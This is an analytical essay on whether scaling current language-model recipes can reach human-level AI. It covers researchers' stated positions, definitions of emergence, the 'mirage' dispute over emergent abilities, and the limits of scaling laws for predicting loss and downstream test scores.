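# Can science settle whether scaling is enough for human-level AI or new breakthroughs are needed?

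## The scaling dispute and the argument that science cannot settle it

In the scaling dispute, artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether today's methods can reach human-level ability. Some expect them to do so once developers give them enough computing power and data, while others think it will take an idea nobody has had yet. Whether anyone can know the answer in advance is a separate question. Researchers have no accepted theory of which new kinds of behaviour appear at which scale, and this is the basis of one argument that science cannot settle the dispute.

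### Models, training and scale

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the network on text drawn from much of the written internet, compares its prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more probable.

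Loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out data, meaning text it did not see in training, so lower is better. The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

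The recipe consists of the architecture (how the network is wired), the training objective, the kind of data and the training procedure. Scaling up a recipe means keeping all of these fixed while adding more compute and data. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest (*Ilya Sutskever*). More data and compute would reliably produce a better model, he said, while a research project might produce nothing.

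The recipe has changed, though. Training a model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, which researchers call pre-training, is now only the first stage. Developers then add reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the finished attempt, and the training procedure uses that score to adjust every step that led to it. Each attempt can be very long and the model learns fairly little from it, so this stage can use a lot of compute. Sutskever wondered whether this was still "scaling", or whether people were just looking for better ways to use their machines.

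The scaling claim is that a particular recipe, given enough compute and data, will reach a particular level of ability. The breakthrough claim is that no feasible amount of compute and data will take that recipe to that level, so a new method is needed. Both claims could be true if "enough" is more than the world can supply. Patel (2023) comes close to holding both in *Will scaling work?*, an imagined debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. He thinks it fairly clear that some amount of scaling would produce an AI able to automate most mental work, but his Skeptic estimates that the text needed might be 100,000 times the text available.

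### From the bitter lesson to the scaling hypothesis

The dispute is older than language models. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that learned by adjusting the strength of the connections between its units. By the early 1970s most of the field preferred to write rules by hand. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes researchers who asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from the field's history that general methods that rely on raw computation usually beat systems into which people have built their own understanding.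 He did not specify a particular method or predict how far any one of them would go.

The lesson became a forecast with GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and an architecture that Gwern thought already obsolete. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, yet it could do arithmetic, translate or unscramble anagrams when given a few examples in the prompt. The returns to scaling were not tailing off, although Gwern had suspected that they were and that further scaling would be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. These results led to the scaling hypothesis, which holds that intelligence requires only simple neural units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at a large enough scale.

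Gwern's essay is the founding document of the optimistic side, yet it already contains most of the pessimistic argument about what anyone can know. Gwern observes that almost nothing in GPT-3's standard test scores would have led a reader to expect its more surprising abilities, and asks, without answering, how anyone is to predict "what emerges when". The essay also grants that the scaling hypothesis is difficult to prove before somebody has built the system. Gwern concludes that the experts who failed to foresee GPT-3 had no coherent model of how progress happens. That criticism is fair, but betting correctly on a curve doesn't amount to having such a model either.

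### Who holds what in late 2026

What AI systems can now do bears on these positions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* summarises a post of 6 September by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which says that models operate computers, work with people and other AI systems, and carry out research projects. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-6 Astra model because of its skill in cybersecurity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, responded to that model by declaring that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across the full range of tasks) had arrived. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, pointed to a reported AI-backed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI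 chief warns* reports that Wang took the proof as a sign that machines are overtaking the best human experts. If the proof stands up, it will be much harder to argue that these systems only repeat what they have read.

Most of the remaining scepticism is of a different kind. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues plainly that breakthroughs are needed. Before he left the company in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), as quoted in Transformer. His start-up, AMI Labs, is working towards systems that would predict a compressed, abstract description of what they observe, whereas language models predict the next word. The systems would also learn by acting and observing the results.

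Sutskever's view is more qualified. In the Patel interview he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and said that the field was now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He thought a hundred times more scale would make models different but would not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every trick, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and goes on to the better career. The interview came some ten months before GPT-6 Astra, but better test scores alone do not answer his objection. He already found models' scores puzzlingly good compared with their economic effect.

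He has not turned against big computers either. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July on his company's new hardware. Other investors are backing the same mixture of new ideas and large machines. The Economist counted 29 new research laboratories founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, a figure given by Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

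Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been unsure whether scaling is enough. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that if pushed he would side with those who think one or two more big innovations are necessary. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of the final system, and perhaps the only one, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end. By April, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he put the odds that any big idea is missing at "about 50-50". The unsolved problems he listed there were continual learning (a model that goes on learning after its training ends), long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency.

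His predicted dates for AGI have changed faster than his list. In January he put AGI five to ten years away. By October, in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it within two to three years. The shorter estimate doesn't show that he now accepts the scaling claim, because he may expect someone to find the missing idea sooner.

Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a room of students that he would bet on "another new architecture" that improves on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, an earlier design. In March 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this as a concession that scaling is not enough, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. I think Altman's words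 don't support that reading.

Someone can bet that a better design exists and still think the present one would reach AGI anyway, and Altman reportedly told the same students that a second-year undergraduate would graduate into a world with AGI. Marcus himself takes a firmer position. He has argued since at least 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI, and he adds that so far it hasn't. Believers in scaling can accept that it hasn't yet and still forecast that it will.

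Several leading figures at the laboratories expect capabilities to keep rising. Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* quotes Pachocki's warning of possible "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". Wang argues that intelligence is no longer the main obstacle, and that specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation are the obstacles that remain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said before 2026 that if you "eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are rising, you come to think AGI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. *AGI, ASI, A\*I* (2026) collects this and similar remarks.

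Few of these people defend the strict claim that scaling a fixed recipe is enough. Pachocki expects AI systems to take a growing part in their own development, which would presumably change the recipe. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". Patel gave 70% odds of AGI by 2040 through scaling combined with better algorithms and hardware. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about how large a change must be to count as a breakthrough.

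*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) makes the same distinction beyond human level, listing more scale and new paradigms as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence. According to the summary in Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență*, the possible limits on scaling are a shortage of good data, diminishing returns and cost.

### The argument in five premises

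The argument that science cannot settle the dispute is reconstructed here from separate remarks that people on both sides make, often in passing.

1. The dispute is about what systems will be able to do, and not about how low their loss will go.
2. Scaling laws predict loss. They do not predict behaviour.
3. No accepted theory fills the gap between loss and behaviour.
4. Without a law or a theory, a forecast of behaviour rests on intuition.
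5. Intuition cannot settle a scientific question.

If all five hold, science cannot settle whether scaling is enough.

The first premise distinguishes the prediction task used in training from the downstream tasks people care about, such as writing a program. Patel's Skeptic says that models already beat humans at predicting the next word, and nobody took that as the arrival of human-level AI. Sutskever is puzzled by a model that does well on hard tests but, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduces a second one, then brings back the first while fixing the second. So there are two gaps, one between prediction loss and test scores and another between test scores and useful work.

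In the second premise, a scaling law is a fitted formula relating loss to model size, amount of data or compute. Such formulas held up well for pre-training. They gave Gwern reason to expect a lower loss from a larger GPT-3, but not the ability to solve anagrams. For newer training recipes, even the expectation of lower loss is less secure. In the 2025 interview, Patel said he knew of no relationship as clean as the one for pre-training and asked what sort of relationship researchers should now look for, but Sutskever did not name one in his reply.

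The best evidence for the third premise comes from people who build or champion these systems. In 2020 Gwern listed basic questions that researchers were still debating, including why large networks generalise better than small ones when they could easily memorise instead. Six years later Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable it is. Patel, who leans towards scaling, calls the theoretical reasons for expecting it to continue murky. The premise requires only that no theory is accepted widely enough to settle which behaviour will appear at which scale, so it can hold even if theorists have something to offer.

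The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is easy to accept too quickly. Many views on scaling do rest on intuition. Hassabis's even odds and Patel's 70% come with no calculation, and Transformer describes the doubt about scaling as "just a hunch", in contrast to a method that keeps working. But besides laws, theories and hunches, forecasters can use trends. They can plot how models have performed on downstream tasks each year and extend the line, which is the advice Patel's Believer ends on. This is better than a hunch because other people can check the data and the fit, but weaker than a law because nothing guarantees that the next ability will lie on the same line as the last. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how strong such a trend is as evidence.

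The fifth premise is that an intuition gives someone who does not share it no reason to accept it. Surveys that combine many researchers' intuitions do not obviously change this. The premise allows that intuitions may be valuable and often right, and the early believers in scaling predicted the past decade of AI progress better than most of their critics.

The five premises also support a narrower conclusion than the one people tend to draw. The third premise is that there is no accepted theory *yet*, so an argument that relies on it can show at most that the dispute cannot be settled now. Showing that it can never be settled would require a reason why no theory could settle it, or why no observation could count as evidence, and the premises contain neither. The Believer in Patel's debate points out that a full understanding of thermodynamics came about a century after the steam engine. On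 that precedent, the missing theory may well arrive, though possibly too late to help anyone decide what to build.

The dispute could also end without a theory, in the way Gwern foresaw, if somebody scales up a known recipe and gets a system of human-level ability. For that to settle the dispute, the two sides would have to agree on what the recipe was and what counts as human level, and at present they agree on neither. Huang says AGI is here, while Hassabis, whose definition covers everything the human mind can do, including inventing general relativity, says it is two or three years off.

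## What counts as a qualitative change in behaviour

The argument's first premise is that the scaling dispute concerns what AI systems will be able to do, not how low their loss will go. The distinction matters most if models can start doing new kinds of things rather than doing old things slightly better. Researchers call such a change qualitative and often call the new behaviour "emergent". But they use "emergent" for at least four different things, and people regularly offer evidence for one as though it were evidence for another.

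### Four things people call emergence

A qualitative change in behaviour most often means a jump in a score. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. On a graph of accuracy against model size, the line stays near zero and then rises steeply.

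Some researchers count a new mechanism inside the model as a qualitative change in behaviour. The usual example is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Its makers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which they had never shown it. This finding was not about scale, since they did not compare a small network with a large one. Krakauer and colleagues point out that another group has since described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and that there is only weak evidence that the network relies on it to predict legal moves.

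Emergence can also mean that a model has become good enough to be worth using. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt, set new records on two question-answering tests, beating models tuned for the task. They do not count this as an emergent ability, because GPT-3's scores had climbed smoothly and predictably with scale. But results like this helped persuade researchers to build general-purpose models instead of a separate model for each task.

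Surprise is a final possible criterion, but it depends on what the observer expected. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. This came close to claiming that a small ability required a breakthrough, and more scale proved them wrong. Google's PaLM kept the one-directional design, and a roughly tenfold increase in compute within the PaLM family was enough to beat chance. Someone who had expected scale to be enough would not have been surprised by this result.

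### Definitions, from physics to language models

The idea owes much to *More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws, but denies that anyone could work out everything else from them. He doesn't formally define emergence, but comes closest when he writes that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", which take new research to understand. For example, physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it.

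One of Anderson's examples shows that a qualitative change can be gradual. The ammonia molecule is a pyramid that flips inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it flip at a measurable rate, although in theory it should. For a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect a flip, and living things make sugar molecules that all spiral the same way. Only the rate of flipping changes along the way, but a molecule that is permanently left- or right-handed is a different kind of thing from one that keeps turning inside out.

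Wei and colleagues adopted a version of Anderson's idea from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." They narrowed it for language models, calling an ability emergent when it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Scores typically stay near the level of random guessing up to some scale, then rise well above that level. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's scores began this rise at about 2 × 10²² training operations and 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA model needed about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

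Wei and colleagues also found 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion were close to guessing. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The scale at which an ability appears can therefore be stated only for a particular way of building and training a model.

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, think this definition is far too broad. A child learns to speak only after several years of effort, so by that definition language would "emerge" in every child, as would every other human mental ability. They prefer two criteria from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. These are sharpness, "transitioning seemingly instantaneously from not present to present",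 and unpredictability, "transitioning at seemingly unforeseeable model scales".

If an ability counts as emergent only when nobody could foresee it, then the claim that nobody can foresee emergent abilities is true by definition and tells us nothing about AI. Anyone who wants to argue from emergence to the limits of forecasting therefore needs a definition that leaves prediction out. In *Emergence*, a long review that starts from physics, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property by novelty alone, meaning that the whole has the property and its individual parts do not. An example is the shininess of a lump of gold, which a single gold atom lacks. He lists unpredictability among the subjective characteristics that people associate with emergence, and says nobody has established that either unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

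In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) gives an objective account of unpredictability. He considers a system S made of small parts, with a rule D that governs how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state P of the system is weakly emergent if and only if P "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation". Someone who knows the rule and the starting point can find out what happens, but only by running the process step by step. This is true however clever they are, because the definition depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether anyone has found one.

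His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions and looks as though it might grow forever, but it settles down after 1,103 steps in an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

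A language model fits these terms reasonably well. The parts are its parameters, the rule is the training procedure that adjusts them, and the external conditions include the training text. If human-level ability were weakly emergent, we could find out whether a bigger model would have it only by training one. That would be a reason to think theory can never settle the dispute in advance, but nobody has shown that any ability of a language model is weakly emergent. Even in the Game of Life, it is possible to find general laws. By running many random starting patterns, an observer can measure how often one of them soon produces a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. This gives a law about random patterns in general, although for most individual patterns the only way to find out is still to run them. Researchers found scaling laws in much the same way, by observing many training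 runs.

### The mirage dispute

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the famous jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that a test which accepts only an exactly correct answer can make many small improvements look like one large one. On six tasks, they had also found that the loss fell for small models whose test scores had not changed. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

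The argument in the 2023 paper assumes that a model's loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as the model grows, so that *p*, the probability it gives the correct token, rises smoothly. Now suppose that a test gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is *p*ᴸ. For a 20-token answer, this gives the following figures.

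| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last one stays near zero until *p* reaches about 0.9 and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At *p* = 0.70 a model gets roughly one answer in 1,250 fully right, so it will usually score zero on a 200-question test and appear unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not independent, but the formula produces curves that closely resemble the published ones.

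To test the idea, they had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They kept the models' answers the same and changed only the scoring. Under exact match, scores on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The jump disappeared when they used token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. When they returned to exact match with many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

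They treated multiple-choice tasks in a similar way. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 if it does not. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51 sees its score jump from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Switching to the Brier score removed the jumps LaMDA had shown on multiple-choice tasks, which answers much of the objection about multiple-choice tests.

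They also created jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the reproductions with an error below a cut-off, the ability to reproduce photographs seemed to appear suddenly.

The paper's most quoted figure is that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. That figure deserves more caution, because these are probably also the two most common ways to mark such tests, so some of the concentration is to be expected. The paper's point about chance is better. With about 220 tasks, 40 ways of scoring and 10 families of models, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to look for a jump, and a few could appear by chance alone.

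Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper makes a weaker claim, that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and cautions against concluding that language models cannot have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully ruled out emergence.

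One reply to the mirage claim is *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve, at a given level of difficulty, unless it has a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument. The result shows that a larger model can acquire an ability that a smaller one cannot, however the test is scored. It does not show that GPT-3 learned to add in this way. A theorist might also work out the minimum number of layers beforehand, so a threshold of this kind can be both sharp and predictable.

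*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the dispute and concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but leave others. Part of the evidence comes from training runs that differ only in their random starting values. The results can fall into two groups, with some runs acquiring the ability and others not. The average over many such runs may rise gradually with scale even though no single run does. The mirage paper allows for something similar, mentioning a hypothesis that networks learn language in separate chunks and can do a task once they have all the chunks it needs.

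### What a smoother score leaves out

The mirage result shows that researchers produced some of the jumps by their choice of score. It does not show that new abilities are predictable, though people often take it that way. To draw a smooth curve for four-digit addition, someone first has to think of testing it and write down the correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their tasks from a list of abilities that other people had already discovered. A forecaster in 2019 might have used their method to predict how fast models would improve at addition, but could not have used it to find out that addition was worth testing in a program trained only to predict the next word. Wei and colleagues remark that we probably still do not know the full range of tasks that existing models can perform from a few examples. Even when someone has named the task, extending the curve to larger models can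 produce a wrong forecast, as the attempts to predict task scores show.

The result also does not show that all-or-nothing scores are the wrong ones to care about. A bank has little use for a sum with one wrong digit, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. On many tasks, exact match fairly measures what the user wants, and the smooth alternative does not. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no study testing whether people judge answers by a threshold.

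The same arithmetic applies to long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 90% of the time. These numbers are only a rough guide, because systems that detect and repair their own mistakes will do better. Still, a drop in the error rate that looks tiny can remove the need for constant supervision.

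### Looking inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think both sides of the mirage dispute used the wrong criteria for emergence. In their view, an ability isn't emergent just because it appears suddenly or surprises people. A program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that jump in its score emergence.

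What they look for is a new and simpler description of the system that still predicts what it will do. At a minimum, a few broad quantities must be able to stand in for a great many detailed ones, which they call "coarse-graining". The standard example is a fluid. An engineer can predict how water will flow from bulk quantities such as its pressure and total mass, without following any of the molecules. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal quantities that explain an ability without reference to billions of separate parameters. The description does not have to appear suddenly. They say that the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

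1. Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a short description.
2. Criticality: a rapid or discontinuous change produces one.
3. Compression: the system makes use of compressed internal representations to become more accurate or efficient.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a new internal "alphabet" in which to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

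Test scores alone cannot establish most of this. Language models learn a lot of structure from human text, and the text may in effect have programmed arithmetic into them. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's internals. Krakauer and colleagues point to one candidate, a study in which a drop in loss coincided with a new internal structure for handling syntax. They find the evidence for emergence in language models suggestive but incomplete.

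Whether GPT-3's ability to add counts as a qualitative change depends on the criterion. Its score jumps with scale under exact match but rises smoothly under edit distance. It crosses a threshold of usefulness, because people want sums that are entirely right, and it surprised many observers. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Schaeffer and colleagues could have discovered from their tests whether it involved a new mechanism, because they scored the model's answers and did not examine its internal workings.

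The first premise therefore holds, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Human-level ability depends on what a system can reliably do, and a model can reach it even if every underlying measure changes smoothly. That makes it harder to argue that behaviour is unpredictable just because it is new. If someone has already named a task and can score it, multiplication may explain part of the gap between loss and behaviour. The harder cases are behaviours nobody has thought to test and abilities that depend on a change inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues write of these cases that "we do not know a priori" which tasks a model will manage simply by getting larger, and which need a qualitative change in its internal structure.

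## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

The argument's second premise is that scaling laws predict loss but not behaviour. They do predict loss well, though over a shorter range than people often assume. The claim that they don't predict behaviour was fair in 2020 but is now too strong. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) forecast a model's score on a test of school mathematics to within three percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But they knew which test they were forecasting, and every problem on it came with a worked solution.

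### The formula for loss

The most widely used scaling law gives a model's loss *L* from its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so even a perfect model could not always predict the next word with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. To find the constants, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choose the values that best fit the measured losses.

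*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, made this formula popular and gave one set of constants for it: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team trained its model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that amount of text, the third term is 0.163, and the formula gives these losses as the model grows.

| Parameters | Extra loss from limited size | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
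|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.21 | 11.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 2.01 | 13.3% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.93 | 14.6% |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 1.89 | 15.2% |

The last column is *e*⁻ᴸ, the geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next tokens. Each tenfold increase in size divides the second term by 10 to the power 0.34, or about 2.2, so each increase lowers the loss by less than half as much as the one before. Making the model a thousand times larger lowers the loss by only about 15%.

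More text also lowers the loss, but training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against tokens. With the best split, *N* grows in proportion to compute to the power β/(α + β), and *D* to compute to the power α/(α + β). Both of the shrinking terms then fall as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β), an exponent of about −0.15 with these constants. Halving the part of the loss above *E* therefore takes about 90 times as much compute.

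Nobody can tell from the formula whether a fall from 1.93 to 1.89 will bring a new ability or just slightly better guesses about punctuation. The constants are also less certain than their decimal places suggest. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and their estimate of *E* was about 1.82, compared with the original 1.69. On the original constants, that difference is about as large as the predicted drop in loss from growing a model from 10 billion to a trillion parameters.

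In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested how well it predicted the performance of one with 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had searched for good hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as how far each update moves the parameters. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, and with 16 they could not estimate it reliably. With 256 they got an accurate one. The smooth curve is therefore a property of well-tuned models, and researchers who tune their models badly may never see it.

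Their laws worked for models up to about ten times larger. When they extended independent estimates much further, the predictions diverged because the estimates of *E* varied widely. At a large enough scale, comparing two laws amounts to comparing their values of *E*, so this variation makes it hard to predict which of two recipes will eventually perform better. Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where the network rescales its internal numbers. If each version had its own *E*, the version that was worse at every size they had trained seemed likely to overtake the other eventually. If they assumed a shared *E*, it never did, and they could not tell from their data which assumption was right.

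### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known forecast from a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes how the company predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. OpenAI fitted a simpler law, *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*, where *C* is compute, to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. The prediction was very close, but outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or compute.

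OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's behaviour on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions and a computer runs them to see whether they work. It based its predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered them before GPT-4's training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast, for the third-easiest group, was very accurate. Its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

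In the formula behind this forecast, the average of −log(pass rate) shrinks as a power of compute. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so −log(pass rate) is infinite for a model that never succeeds. OpenAI therefore had to restrict itself to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. This means the forecast predicted how quickly occasional successes would become regular ones. OpenAI suspected that the same relationship holds for the other problems, but very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to measure.

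OpenAI gave one task, Hindsight Neglect, as an example of what remained hard to predict. In it, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt contains worked examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The final bet has a result that does not match its odds, such as a good bet that lost. A model that has learned from the examples to look only at whether the person won gets this question wrong. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on the task as they got larger. Extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

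### Where the chain from loss to score breaks

Multiple-choice tests look like the easiest case for a forecaster. The model does not have to write anything, and its score comes directly from the same kind of probabilities that make up the loss. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation one step at a time to see where predictability disappears:

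1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written next.
2. Turn the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide this by the total probability on the available options, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

They used five model families and twelve well-known tests. For each question, they calculated how strongly the number at each step correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step did not change the ranking of the models. After the third, only 40% of the questions still had a correlation that high, and the fourth lowered that share further.

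Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is harder to predict than loss because it also depends on how much probability a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.10 and the three wrong options 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. It picks the correct option. A larger model might give the correct option 0.20 but one tempting wrong option 0.25, with the other two unchanged. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61, as a scaling law would predict. But the correct option's share of the four options' total probability has dropped from 50% to 40%, and the larger model picks the wrong option that now has the highest probability.

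Schaeffer and colleagues found that these accidents do not cancel out over a long test. A shift of probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right answer, so there is no reason for the effects to balance. Using the Brier score, which had smoothed away many of the jumps in the mirage dispute, did not help either, so a score can rise smoothly and still be hard to forecast.

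Schaeffer and colleagues think forecasters might do better by also predicting how much probability a model puts on the wrong options. Larger models tend to put more probability on both the correct answer and the plausible wrong ones. But among cases with the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone could predict it well enough.

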